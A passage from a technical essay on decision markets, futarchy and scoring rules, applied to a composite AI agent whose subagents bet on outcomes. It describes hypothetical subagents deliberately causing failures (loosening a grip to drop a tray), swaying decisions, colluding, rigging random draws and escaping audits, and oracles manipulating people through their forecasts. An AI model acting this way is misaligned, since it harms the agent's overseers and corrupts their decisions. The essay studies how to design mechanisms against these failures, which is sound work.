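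Bailey's market fits Hanson's account. Once everyone knew what coin B was, its price was no longer biased, and the market could choose correctly. Dynomight accepted this and offered a second case, in which the bias lasts until the market closes. Each day, the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes at once; if it is 2, the organizer reveals the truth about coin B; otherwise, nothing happens.

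The close and the reveal are equally likely to come first. If the close comes first and coin B has the higher price, the market flips coin B, which lands heads 59% of the time. If the reveal comes first, the market flips coin B only if it always lands heads. The market therefore flips coin B with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795, and the probability that it flips coin B and gets heads is 0.59. This makes a contract on coin B worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents, so the market will choose coin B over coin A if it has to close before the reveal. That mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. By the same calculation, the market would choose coin B even if its chance of always landing heads were only 43%, and the mistake would then lower the chance of heads by 17 points.

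The American Civics Exchange adopted a random closing time to guard against last-minute trading. But when informative news may come at any moment, an unpredictable close creates the bias in Dynomight's second case, so a designer has to accept one of the two problems or find another protection.

Hanson's answer to the second case is to treat waiting as a separate option. Just before each moment when the decision might come, the market would compare flipping coin A, flipping coin B and waiting. A contract on flipping coin B now would be worth 59 cents, because no news could arrive before the flip. Prices could also reflect the value of waiting. Someone sure to learn the truth about coin B before choosing would get heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6, or about 84%. The disadvantage is that this approach needs more markets, and Proph3t has said that running several proposals at once already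 divides the available money between them.

A composite agent can apply Hanson's remedies more easily than a government can. Its designer can let every subagent bet on everything the agent observes, then close the market and have the agent act before it observes anything else. In this respect, selection bias is much easier to prevent than the futarchy exploit, which doesn't depend on timing.

Dynomight also claimed to have proved that no change in the payouts could fix the problem. In the argument, the payout can depend in any way on a bettor's bid, the final price and the outcome, except that the market cancels all bets if the final price is below some cutoff. Two people each expect the market to adopt a policy half the time, and think the policy has an 80% chance of success in those cases. For the other half, one thinks the policy would succeed 60% of the time and the other thinks 20%,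 so their overall estimates are 70% and 50%. Because bets are cancelled whenever the policy isn't adopted, both people expect the same return from any given bid, and no payout rule can get them both to bid their true estimates.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that the market never takes an action whose price is below the cutoff, so it doesn't cover a decision rule with full support. It also applies only to people who bid without knowing the final price. Someone who trades last and has already learned what the others know has only one estimate to report. And a market can choose well with inaccurate prices as long as it ranks the actions correctly. One critic of Dynomight's argument gave the example of amputating a leg to treat cancer, which would be the best treatment only if some unlikely test results came back. People might bid up the price of amputation, knowing that they'd get a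 refund without those results. But if the price rose until the doctors were about to amputate anyway, the same people would hurry to sell. This works only if they have time to react, which they don't in Dynomight's second case.

### Bronze bulls and bailouts

A later critic argued that futarchy is a parasite on the organization it governs, because traders profit from a bias that harms the organization. For example, someone might propose that the United States spend half a billion dollars on a huge bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would do slight harm, but traders might think that a market would approve it only in good times. They would then expect welfare to be higher if the statue were approved than if it were rejected, so the market would approve it. Conversely, the market could reject a beneficial bailout because traders might take its approval as a sign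 that a crisis was coming.

Suppose that good and bad times are equally likely, that welfare is 50 points higher in good times, and that building the statue lowers welfare by 5 points in either case. Traders expect the market to approve the statue in 70% of good times and 30% of bad ones. Relative to bad times without the statue, expected welfare is 0.7 × 50 − 5 = 30 if it is approved and 0.3 × 50 = 15 if it is rejected. The statue wins by 15 points even though it lowers welfare by 5. It would still win if the market approved it in just 56% of good times and 44% of bad ones.

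The critic replies to Hanson that this doesn't require outside news. Traders have different information about the economy, and each can treat the market's decision as a clue to what the others know. If they come to believe that only prosperous countries build bronze bulls, their bets will make that true. The belief is also convenient, because a trader who has heard bad news about the economy would otherwise have to bet in both markets, not knowing which one would be cancelled.

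This is less convincing for the moment just before the close. By then, traders can see both prices and know which option will win, so they learn nothing more about the economy from the decision. If the statue is about to win, they have good evidence that times are good and should expect rejecting it to be slightly better. But the market will refund all bets on what happens after a rejection, so nobody profits by correcting the price of those bets, and the belief that rejection means hard times can persist without being tested. At the close, the bronze bull example therefore depends on the same refund as A's forecast about taking the 10, although here every trader may be honest.

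A proposer can also create selection bias on purpose. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a $600,000 advertising campaign that is worth $1.2 million if a major exchange agrees to take part and $100,000 if it doesn't. With a 20% chance of agreement, the campaign loses $280,000 on average. But if the answer will arrive while people are trading, a bet on the campaign counts mostly in the cases where the exchange has agreed and the campaign gains $600,000. The proposer therefore does best to submit the campaign before knowing the answer. MetaDAO's five-day average seems especially open to this because, although it protects against someone who moves the price at the last minute, it includes prices from days when traders were still waiting for news.

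The essay's solution is to have people review proposals and reject those that are vague or leave important facts unsettled. It acknowledges that the reviewers could then approve harmful proposals of their own and block everyone else's. In a composite agent, some part would have to decide which actions the market may consider, and a subagent that controlled that part could prevent an action without placing a bet.

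### A grants contest with play money

Optimism, a blockchain organization, tried futarchy in 2025, using play-money bets to decide which projects would get grants. Forecasters estimated how much each of 22 projects would increase the deposits held on Optimism's network of blockchains over 84 days if it received a grant. The five projects with the highest forecasts each got 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. A committee, the Grants Council, ranked the same projects for comparison.

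Before the experiment began, a participant, joanbp, asked in *Futarchy experiment* whether forecasters would have a reason to make their own predictions come true by backing the projects that were easiest to hype. An organizer replied that the further a forecast strayed from reality, the more others would gain by correcting it.

Large errors in the forecasts went uncorrected. *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the final figures were about $200 million too high. The forecasts for the five winners added up to $239 million, while one reader put the actual gain at about $31 million. The organizers suggested several reasons: forecasters had no real money at stake, some may have inflated their estimates to win grants for particular projects, and the markets' starting value of 50 million play tokens may have served as an anchor. The ten highest forecasts were all between $37 million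 and $59 million, which fits the last explanation well. The organizers had also removed 4,122 suspected bots from the sign-ups, leaving 430 forecasters. Influence would have been easy to gain with fake accounts, since each new account came with 50 free play tokens.

The market's choices were better than its forecasts. Its five projects gained about $32.5 million more than the committee's top five. Most of the difference came from one project, which had missed the committee's top five by a single point. The market also picked the worst performer of all. A committee member objected that the committee had been given little more than a list of names, which made it a poor comparison. The two lists shared two projects, and the three that differed on each are too few to show which method is better.

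It also measured which projects grew, but a project might have grown just as much without a grant. *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* studies the effect of the grants separately, using a regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. The method assumes that nobody can control which side of the cutoff a case falls on. In this contest, the fifth and sixth projects had the same forecast to the nearest $100,000, so a very small bet could have decided which of them got the last grant.

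## Bettors who can bring about the outcome themselves

A bettor can sometimes win by acting on the world directly, without swaying a decision. For example, an employee who bets that a product will ship late can delay it. This couldn't happen with the bets on rain, since neither subagent could make it rain.

Suppose action x is carrying a tray of glasses across a room. Subagent A controls the grip, and the record of actions shows only that the agent carried the tray, so a drop counts as an observation and the market pays out on it. The other subagents put the chance of a drop at 1%. A has 1% of the wealth and bets it all on a drop, which raises the price to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0199. A then loosens its grip, and its share of the wealth rises to 0.01/0.0199, or just over 50%. If A had bet everything on a safe crossing and held on tightly, its share would have risen from 1% to only 1.01%.

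### Why ordinary odds favour rare events

A bet on an event costs p and pays 1 if the event happens, so someone who can force the event earns a return of (1 − p)/p. Someone who can prevent it can buy the opposite bet for 1 − p and earn a return of p/(1 − p).

| Price of the event | Return on forcing it | Return on preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 900% | 11% |
| 0.01 | 9,900% | 1% |

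When an event is priced at 0.01, a bettor who can cause it has far more to gain from the market than one who can prevent it. Betting on the event and then causing it earns a profit of 99 times the stake, which is 9,801 times the return on betting against it and preventing it.

Forcing a rare event may also be harder than preventing it, but probably not by as much. The Fisher information metric, which measures how easily two probabilities can be distinguished using data, is a crude guide to the difficulty. By this metric, the distance from 1% to 100% is about 15 times the distance from 1% to 0%. Breaking something unexpectedly is also often easier than building it.

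### Deposits and loans

One remedy is to make bets on rare events tie up more money. When an event has a price p below 1/2, anyone who bets on it must also deposit 1 − 2p, which the market returns whatever happens. The bettor's outlay is then p + (1 − 2p) = 1 − p, the same as for a bet against the event. Raising or lowering the event's probability by x now gives the same return, x/(1 − p). Forcing an event priced at 0.01 still returns 99 times as much as preventing it, because forcing it raises its probability by 99 percentage points, while preventing it lowers its probability by only one.

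A second scheme removes this remaining difference by applying the same formula to prices above 1/2, where 1 − 2p is negative and becomes a loan. Someone betting against the drop at 99 cents pays 1 cent and borrows 98. If the tray arrives safely, the bet pays a dollar and the bettor repays the loan, turning 1 cent into 2. A bettor who forces or prevents any event now makes a 100% profit, whatever the price.

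The table compares the schemes for an event priced at 0.01. The last two rows give the expected return of an honest forecaster who can't affect the event.

| | Ordinary odds | Deposit | Deposit and loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing the event | 9,900% | 100% | 100% |
| Preventing it | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Believing its chance is 2% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Believing its chance is 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% |

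Both schemes cut the reward for spotting an underrated danger by a factor of 100. The second also greatly raises the return on betting against a danger, so it would probably attract money to that side and push the prices of rare events too low.

Outside lenders can undo the first scheme. The deposit always comes back, so a lender can safely advance it for a small fee. If the fee is 1%, a bettor can buy the 1-cent bet with about 2 cents of its own money and get back almost 50 times that amount by forcing the event.

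The loans in the second scheme are harder to get around because they carry risk. The market takes the 98 cents from the deposit of whoever bet on the drop. If the drop happens, that bettor has to recover the money from the borrower, and if the borrower can't pay, the bettor's profit shrinks from 99 cents to 1 cent.

A composite agent can protect the first scheme by forbidding its subagents to lend to one another. The second is hard to run in a closed market, because a subagent with little wealth could owe far more than it has. If the market made each borrower keep enough wealth to cover its possible debt, a bet against the drop would again tie up 99 cents and return only 1%. Neither scheme stops A from profiting when it drops the tray. A would double its stake each time, so it would need six drops instead of one to go from 1% of the wealth to more than half.

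### Paying forecasters so that nobody wants a failure

A designer who knows which outcomes are bad can try to remove the incentive to cause them. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, give the examples of a market on terrorist attacks that encourages terrorism and a company's market on a product release that encourages sabotage. The first worry led the US Congress to shut down a proposed market of that kind. Shi and colleagues call a mechanism principal-aligned if it never rewards a forecaster for an action that harms whoever runs the mechanism (the principal). *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* describes their model as one in which forecasters report first and may then act to change the probabilities.

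With two outcomes, success and failure, the condition is that a forecaster must receive at least as much after a success as after a failure, whatever it reported. Otherwise, a forecaster could make a report that lets it gain by turning a success into a failure. The ordinary quadratic score breaks this condition. A forecaster who gives success a probability r loses (1 − r)² after a success and r² after a failure, so one who reported 0.1 is better off by 0.8 if the project fails.

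Adding a bonus of 1 for success solves this problem. The bonus doesn't depend on the report r, so honesty still maximizes the expected score. The resulting score, which Othman and Sandholm designed for a single expert, is 2r higher after a success than after a failure. Since 2r is never negative, the expert has no reason to sabotage the chosen action afterwards.

This protection is expensive because every forecaster needs its own stake in success. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism must in the worst case pay out roughly n times as much as one without the protection. They find a similar increase in payments when the principal's preferences are uncertain or the forecasters can take only certain actions.

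A market scoring rule is cheaper because its traders' stakes mostly cancel. Under the quadratic score, a trader who moves the price from a to b gains 2(b − a) more if the project succeeds than if it fails. If ten traders move the price from 0.5 to 0.9, their combined stake in success is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and a hundred traders would have the same combined stake. If the ten traders instead each report 0.9 under the score with the bonus, each has a stake of 1.8, and the combined stake is 18. Under the market scoring rule, however, any trader who lowers the price wants the project to fail.

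The comparison needs a minimum reward for accuracy, since a mechanism that paid nobody would be principal-aligned and cost nothing. In an erratum, Shi and colleagues say that a score provides incentive c if any fixed report, chosen without thought, risks earning at least c less in expectation than an honest one. With the quadratic score, the safest fixed report is 0.5, which can earn up to 0.25 less than an honest report, so the score provides an incentive of 0.25.

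The same idea applies to quantities. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a worker who knows roughly how long a task will take and can also slow it down. A penalty for the squared error of the forecast would give the worker a reason to dawdle. A worker who forecasts eight days but finishes in five can avoid any penalty by handing the work in on day eight.

Bacon and colleagues show that the score must reward accurate forecasts while always falling as the completion time rises. They do this by adding a term that depends only on the completion time. For a task that can take up to ten days, one such score is

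−20t + 2tf − f²,

where t is the actual time and f the forecast. The best forecast is still the expected time, because only the last two terms depend on f. But after forecasting eight days, the worker scores −84 for finishing on day five and −96 for waiting until day eight. A fixed payment can make the totals positive.

They also require that the worker and manager can't gain by colluding. If one is scored higher for a late forecast and the other for an accurate one, the two can agree on a late date and work slowly enough to finish on it. Their combined score must therefore also fall with every day of delay. Subagents could collude in the same way, with one making a forecast and another making it come true.

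### When acting has its own cost

Bettors sometimes care more about other things than about the market. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) models two employees who work on a project and bet on whether it will succeed. Each week, each employee chooses whether to work hard. The project's chance of success is the average fraction of weeks they work hard, weighted by each employee's influence on the project. They trade under a quadratic market scoring rule and can infer each other's past effort from the prices.

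If hard work brings a net reward, both employees work hard and report honestly. If it brings a net cost, both loaf, the project fails, and the market correctly forecasts the failure. In either case, they work just as hard as they would have without the market. But if hard work brings neither a cost nor a reward, they may loaf and also report falsely in one round to profit from correcting the price later.

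The cost of effort must be large enough compared with what the market pays. For employees with equal influence, it must be more than 1/8 per week, on a scale where scores range from −1 to 1. Di and colleagues prove their main results for two rounds of trading and extend the case with a reward to four rounds. They list several limits of their model. It has only two traders, who are indifferent to risk. Hard work is either costly for both or rewarding for both, and neither trader fully anticipates the other's later moves.

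The result suggests keeping market stakes small compared with wages and other reasons for doing the job well. Di and colleagues describe earlier work that proposed limiting trades, which would help, but they point out that a limit can also keep traders from revealing all they know. A subagent usually has no wage outside the market. If A loses nothing by loosening the grip, it is like the employees who neither lose nor gain anything from effort itself, which is the case where honesty breaks down.

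### Words, votes and maps

Public prediction markets now take bets on events whose outcome one person can decide in seconds. In October 2025, near the end of an earnings call, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following a prediction market on what the company would say. He then read out "Bitcoin", "Ethereum", "blockchain", "staking" and "Web3", and everyone who had bet that those words would be said won. Armstrong isn't known to have bet, but anyone who knew of the plan could have made money without any skill at forecasting.

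The exchange Kalshi forbids people to bet on events they can influence. In February 2026, it announced that it had fined a candidate for governor of California and suspended them for five years for betting about $200 on their own race. The federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, publicised the case and noted that it could also act against such trading. The ban is broader than Shi and colleagues' condition would require, because it also covers candidates who bet on themselves to win. Such a bet gives a candidate a reason to campaign harder, and only a bet on losing would give them a reason to throw the race.

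A person can also influence how a bet is settled by changing the record of what happened. In November 2025, someone edited the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine to show a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad. Another exchange, Polymarket, was using the map to settle bets on whether Russia would capture the town. The institute removed the edit and called it unauthorised.

*Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) proposes a way to let people judge the result of a market in which they hold bets. After trading ends, a group of arbiters vote on whether the event happened, and each share pays a fraction of a dollar equal to the fraction of arbiters who voted yes. With ten arbiters, an arbiter who holds 100 shares can gain only $10 by changing their vote, whereas under majority rule they could gain $100.

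To offset that gain, the mechanism pays arbiters for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague. The payments make a dishonest vote cost kδ/2 on average, where k sets the size of the payments. The quantity δ measures how clear the question is: it is how much more likely a colleague is to have seen evidence for "yes" when the arbiter has seen it too than when the arbiter has seen evidence for "no". If an arbiter holds n shares and there are m arbiters, honesty is best as long as the others are honest and

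k ≥ 2n/(mδ).

With ten arbiters, 100 shares and a δ of 0.8, k must be at least 25, so the arbiters may cost up to $250 in total. A hundred arbiters would each have a tenth as much influence and need a tenth as much pay, so the limit on the total would still be $250.

Trading fees cover these payments. If the question is perfectly clear and no arbiter accounts for more than 0.1% of the money at risk, a fee of between 4% and 5% is enough, even if arbiters can trade repeatedly and buy all their shares at the lowest possible price. The fee also limits the reward for forcing rare events. At 5%, nobody would sell a share for less than about 4.8 cents, or 5 cents with the buyer's fee, so the return on forcing an event is at most 19 times the outlay. But market prices then can't represent probabilities below about 4.8%.

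Freeman and colleagues have to limit how much each arbiter spends, because an arbiter with enough shares would always gain by lying. They suggest choosing the arbiters after trading ends, so that nobody can bet on a market knowing they will judge it. Arbiters could still earn more by all voting the same way without checking what happened.

A composite agent has the same problem if one of its subagents interprets the camera footage that shows whether the tray fell. The fees are harder to apply to subagents, because each may hold a large share of the wealth. If one arbiter accounts for half of the money at risk, the same guarantee requires a fee of about 160%.

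### Restricting subagents

Kalshi could punish the candidate because it knew who had placed the bet and could enforce a fine. No court or regulator enforces the rules of an internal market, and taking weight away from a subagent may not work if it already has enough to influence the enforcement. But the designer can restrict subagents before they act, for example by barring A from betting on the tray. This requires knowing that A controls the grip, and it excludes the subagent that probably knows most about whether the tray will fall.

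Another possible restriction follows from a result by Oesterheld and Conitzer. They show that when a principal acts on advice from several experts, no expert should be able to profit if the project fails, at least when each expert's information could overturn the others' advice. If the principal is a company, the experts may buy its shares but not short them. But the company then can't pay experts according to how much they change its beliefs, so an expert whose evidence turns out to be useless still expects to be paid.

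Inside a composite agent, even this restriction isn't enough. A company can pay all its employees more after a success, but subagents want weight, and their weights always add up to 1. If one subagent has more weight after a success than it would after a failure, another must have less. So unless every weight is the same after either outcome, at least one subagent gains from failure, and multiplying all their payoffs by n doesn't help.

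A designer could avoid this by giving some weight to a passive member that never bets and always favours a fixed default action. Suppose A and B each have 40% of the weight and the passive member has 20%. A gives success a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.3. The market changes A's and B's weights by a tenth of the quadratic score with the bonus, and the passive member gains or loses enough weight to keep the total at 100%.

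| | A | B | Passive member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight after a success | 0.499 | 0.451 | 0.050 |
| Weight after a failure | 0.319 | 0.391 | 0.290 |

Both subagents now have more weight after a success. If the true chance of success is 0.9, A's expected gain is 0.081 and B's is 0.045, so A, the better forecaster, still gains more. The passive member would soon run out of weight, so the market would have to tax the others to replenish its supply.

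The passive member must also influence the agent's actions. If the agent ignored it and considered only the balance between A and B, B would have 47% of the active weight after a success and 55% after a failure, and would again prefer failure. So after a failure, more than a quarter of the influence over the agent's next action must go to a member that learns nothing. This arrangement protects only against deliberate failures. A could still gain unearned weight by secretly causing a success that the others thought unlikely.

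## Choosing at random and weighting payments by the odds of the choice

A subagent loses nothing by lying about an action the agent never takes. The agent can penalize such lies by choosing at random, with some chance of taking every action, and paying more for forecasts about the unlikely ones. In 2011, Chen and colleagues worked out payments that make honest forecasts strictly best for every action at once.

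### Dividing the score by the chance of the action

Suppose the agent takes action a with probability d(a), which is above zero for every action. If outcome o follows, it pays a forecaster s(pₐ, o)/d(a), where pₐ is the forecast for that action and s is any strictly proper score. A forecaster who believes qₐ expects

Σₐ d(a) Σₒ qₐ(o) s(pₐ, o)/d(a) = Σₐ Σₒ qₐ(o) s(pₐ, o).

The chances of choosing each action cancel out of the forecaster's expected payment, so the forecaster can't gain by changing them. This leaves an ordinary expected score for each action, which only an honest forecast maximizes. The chances cancel in the same way under a market scoring rule.

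In the hiring example, the market gives the two developers a 60% and an 80% chance of finishing on time, and an expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. Suppose the manager hires the first developer with probability 0.1. If that developer is hired, correcting the price earns the expert 10 × ln(0.7/0.6), or 1.54, for an on-time finish and costs 10 × ln(0.4/0.3), or 2.88, for a late one. The expert's average gain over all cases is 0.022, and it would be the same if the first developer's chance of being hired were 0.9. Pushing the second developer's price down to 69% used to be free, but now costs the expert 0.031 on average, which is more than the expert can earn from the truth about the first. Encouraging honesty in this way lowers the manager's chance of success from 80% to 79%.

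Full support, meaning that every action has some chance of being chosen, is also necessary. Without it, the earlier argument about two experts who swap reports shows that no score can make honesty strictly best. A flat fee would give experts no reason to lie, but it wouldn't reward accuracy. Chen and colleagues compare the requirement to sampling, because the decision maker needs an unbiased estimate of several possible futures and can get one only by sometimes choosing each of them.

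The guarantee covers one report at a time. A trader who will trade again may still mislead the others and then profit by correcting them, as in an ordinary prediction market. The guarantee also covers only market payments, so if A has its own reason to want x, dividing the score by the odds doesn't remove it. Suppose each percentage point A adds to its forecast for x raises the chance of x by a point, and that A values x at 0.1 on the scale of the quadratic score. A then does best to overstate its forecast for x by five points. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) still describes full support with corrected payments as the way to restore honesty when forecasts drive decisions. The case it studies is harder because the forecaster's stake in the decision is a reward from the task itself, which the designer of the score doesn't pay.

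### Bettors who can lose only what they own

As any action's chance approaches zero, the possible payments grow without limit. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest starting from a budget. For each action, the decision maker takes the most it could owe, before scaling, and divides it by the budget. The result is the lowest chance it can give that action. The manager could owe 0.154 for the correction to the first developer's price, so a budget of 1.54 allows a chance of 0.1, and a chance of 0.01 requires a budget of 15.4. The decision maker gives any remaining probability to the action that looks best.

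The expert also needs enough money to cover its losses. Suppose it owns 1 unit and the market forgives any debt beyond that. If the manager hires the first developer, an honest forecast gains 1.54 or loses 1, for an average of 0.78. Claiming that the developer is certain to finish on time gains 5.1 or loses 1, for an average of 3.3. Forgiving debts therefore rewards experts for exaggerating. If the market requires a deposit instead, the expert can afford only about a third of the bet, or about a thirtieth if the developer's chance of being hired were 0.01. Everyone then has to bet less, so it takes correspondingly longer to find out who is right.

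Kelly bettors can't go into debt, because the market multiplies their wealth by a positive factor. For them, the correction is to raise the factor by which A's odds against B would usually change to the power 1/d(a), then rescale the weights to add up to 1. In the earlier example, A correctly gives success a 0.7 chance after x and B gives it 0.5, while both correctly give it 0.8 after y. The logarithm of A's odds then rises by an average of 0.082 per round, whatever the chance of x. Claiming that success has only a 0.3 chance after y would reduce that average by 0.53, so A has no reason to lie if it wants to maximize its expected log odds.

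However, A may care about its weight instead, and weight can't exceed 1. The table assumes that A and B start with equal weights.

| Chance of x | A's odds after x succeeds | A's odds after x fails | A's average gain in weight per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.021 |
| 0.1 | 29 to 1 | 1 to 165 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | over 10¹⁴ to 1 | under 1 to 10²² | 0.002 |

When the agent has only a 0.01 chance of choosing x, the market should pay A a hundred times as much for being right about x, but A can't win more than B owns. A therefore gains about ten times as much weight per round if the agent always takes x, so A again has a reason to sway the choice. The swings in weight are also dangerous. In the middle row, x fails in 30% of its trials, and a single failure leaves the better forecaster with less than 1% of the weight.

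### Tickets that nobody refunds

Ordinary traders may find it easier to buy tickets than to submit scored forecasts. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) designs a ticket for each pair of action and outcome. The ticket pays 1/d(a), where d(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a, if the agent takes the action and the outcome follows. Otherwise it pays nothing. If the first developer has a 10% chance of being hired, a ticket on that developer finishing on time costs 60 cents and can pay $10. Someone who thinks the developer has a 70% chance of finishing on time values the ticket at 0.1 × 0.7 × $10, or 70 cents, but expects to lose the 60 cents 93% of the time.

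The buyer can't lose more than the price of the ticket, so the market's operator doesn't have to collect debts. The operator takes on the risk instead. In a numerical example by Wang and Pfeiffer, a trader in a logarithmic market moves the estimated chance of success from 50% to 88% for one action and from 50% to 27% for another. The table shows the most each side could lose.

| Chance of the first action | Trader, scored forecast | Market, scored forecast | Trader, tickets | Market, tickets |
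|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 14.3 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 17.9 |
| 0.01 | 143 | 57 | 2.1 | 198 |

No one can calculate the market's greatest possible loss in advance, because traders may buy any number of tickets on the action that the agent eventually takes. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on this risk. A composite agent has no outside insurers, and its subagents can't win more than they own between them.

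Tickets end the refund that protected A when it kept control in the case of the 5 and the 10 by betting that the 10 was worthless. A's tickets on the 10 expire if the agent takes the 5 and lose if it takes the 10, so A would have to buy new ones every round to hold the price down. Honest bettors on the 10 also lose their stakes whenever the agent takes the 5, though their rare winnings make up for this.

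The agent must draw its actions fairly, using random numbers that no subagent can influence. A subagent can in effect bet on an action by buying a ticket on every possible outcome of that action. If the action has a probability of 0.1, the tickets cost $1 in total and pay $10 if the agent takes it. A subagent that could fix the draw would therefore multiply its money by ten each time.

### Putting money on actions

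Subagents can also back actions directly, without forecasting their results. One proposal, from an online discussion of the futarchy exploit, borrows from EXP3, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among actions when only the chosen action's result is visible. The agent draws each action with a probability equal to its share of the money. The backers of the chosen action pay according to how far its result falls short of the best possible result, and the backers of the other actions receive the money.

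In EXP3, if the chosen action had probability d and its result falls short by ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, the money behind it is multiplied by e^(−ηℓ/d), where η sets the speed of learning. The algorithm then rescales the money to keep the total at 1. Suppose A puts its 51% on taking the 5, B puts its 49% on taking the 10, and η is 0.1. Taking the 5 falls short by 0.5, so the logarithm of A's odds drops by 0.05/d whenever the agent takes the 5. The agent does this with probability d, so the average drop is 0.05 per round, whatever A's current weight. After 100 typical rounds, A's odds are about 1 to 140, whereas in the futarchy it would have kept its 51% forever.

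The agent that copies its own price also chooses at random, but A's weight rose there when the agent took the action A had predicted, whereas here it depends on how well the action turned out. An action's backers lose ηℓ on average, however likely the action is to be chosen, so a subagent does best to back the action it expects to have the smallest shortfall. With a suitable η, EXP3's expected total shortfall over n rounds with K actions exceeds that of the best single action by at most √(2nK ln K), as long as each action's results don't depend on the agent's draws. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the limit is 167.

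A subagent that backs the right action can still lose wealth through bad luck. If y succeeds 80% of the time and x 70%, y's backers pay after one in five of its trials. With η at 0.1, they need about 460 rounds on average to go from equal wealth to 100 times the wealth of x's backers. The scheme also rewards sabotage, since a subagent that backs x gains when y fails. A subagent that controls the agent's grip could back some other action and drop the tray whenever the agent picks it up.

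The same proposal would run decision markets alongside these bets, using their forecasts only to reduce the noise. For example, the agent might take the 10 with probability 0.1. In each round, it would start with the market's forecast as its estimate of the 10's value, then add ten times the forecast's error if it takes the 10. An honest forecast of 9.9 gives an estimate of 9.9 in most rounds and 10.9 in the rest. If A has pushed the forecast down to 4, the estimates are 4 and 64. Both average exactly 10, so A's lie makes the estimates far noisier but can't bias them. The commenter expected that someone could prove an optimality theorem for such a combination but offered no proof.

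### Sealing some of the forecasts

Another way to use chance is to hide a forecast at random and score it only when nobody has used it. Provided nothing leaks, a hidden forecast can't affect the outcome it predicts. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) were concerned that a machine built only to answer questions might manipulate people through its answers. They proposed a counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody will read its answer. *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that a plain sequence predictor can do this too, if it forecasts the next observation on the assumption that someone will erase its forecast.

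In the running example, the agent could seal A's bet in one round out of ten, chosen at random after A has bet. It would then act on the remaining bets, open A's bet after seeing the outcome, and change A's weight only in sealed rounds. With the earlier forecasts of 0.9 and 0.3 for x, the agent takes y in a sealed round, and A's odds against B fall to a seventh of their previous value.

Sealed rounds apply the earlier test of whether a forecast would have been right without the forecaster's influence. They also let the agent see what happens when it acts without A, which it could not calculate.

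An auditor can compare a subagent's accuracy in rounds where the agent uses its bet with its accuracy in sealed rounds, where the agent doesn't. A's logarithmic score for predicting the action averages −0.11 when the agent uses its bet and −2.30 when it doesn't, while its score for predicting rain is the same in both. Smaller differences take more rounds to detect. If a subagent is right 90% of the time when the agent uses its forecasts and 80% when it doesn't, the auditor needs about 64 sealed rounds for the gap to reach two standard errors. If the agent seals one round in twenty, that means nearly 1,300 rounds in total. A gap isn't proof of bad intent, since an honest forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. A useful warning has the opposite effect, because it looks wrong in the rounds where the agent heeds it.

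Sealing one subagent's bets at a time does not work against subagents that control an action jointly, as A and C did earlier, so the agent has to seal their bets in the same rounds. Sealing every subagent's bets at once would handle all coalitions, but the agent would then need another way to choose its action.

Sealed rounds also test only predictions of what happens when the forecast is withheld, which may not be what the agent needs to know. A news network that scored its forecasts of bank runs only when it didn't broadcast them would learn to predict the number of runs without a broadcast, and its forecasts would be wrong whenever it aired them. *underspecification of oracle ai* points out that if a forecaster's training examples never include a forecast that affects the outcome, the training doesn't determine how it will behave when its forecasts do. The essay also considers it quite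 likely that an oracle must be myopic to be safe, caring only about its score for the present forecast. A subagent that wants weight in later rounds might use an unsealed forecast to bring about a situation it can predict well in the next sealed round.

### How much chance is enough?

Random choices could also help a futarchy, whose prices mislead when an action's approval is a sign of good or bad times. *futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* calculates that letting a coin decide a small share of proposals would barely help. In the example of the bronze bull, if a coin decided 5% of proposals, the statue's approval rate would fall from 70% to 69% in good times and rise from 30% to 31% in bad times, and its lead would shrink only from 15 points to 14. The coin would have to decide three quarters of all proposals to eliminate the lead.

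That calculation assumes ordinary payments. Suppose the market instead divides each payment by the chance that the action had when trading closed. The chance of building the statue is 0.975 if traders favour it and 0.025 if they oppose it. A bet on what happens once the statue is built then counts 39 times as heavily in the second case, which exactly offsets how rarely the statue is built then. Good and bad times therefore get their proper weights, and the statue loses by 5 points. The theorem of Chen and colleagues describes a payout system that rewards causal forecasts and lets someone act on them, contrary to the essay's claim that none can, provided traders can cover the larger losses.

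The essay also considers an advisory market that settles bets only when a coin makes the decision and refunds them otherwise. Suppose the coin decides 1% of contracts, and officials otherwise give the contract to the firm with the higher price 80% of the time. A bad contractor that bids up its own price would win 79% of contracts through the officials' choices, and its bets would be settled in only 0.5% of cases. It could afford to risk almost 160 times the value of the contract, while anyone betting against it would tie up money for a 0.5% chance of a profit. Multiplying the payments by 200 would restore the proper incentives, but everyone would then need 200 times as much money to back the same bets.

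In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson agrees that random decisions would be effective but harmful, and notes that occasionally dropping a good proposal does much less harm than carrying out a bad one. He therefore suggests that a futarchy reject at random about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. This would test the belief that only a country in trouble turns down a bronze bull. It would not prevent the futarchy exploit, because a proposal whose price a rich trader has pushed down would still have no chance of being adopted.

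### Actions too bad to try

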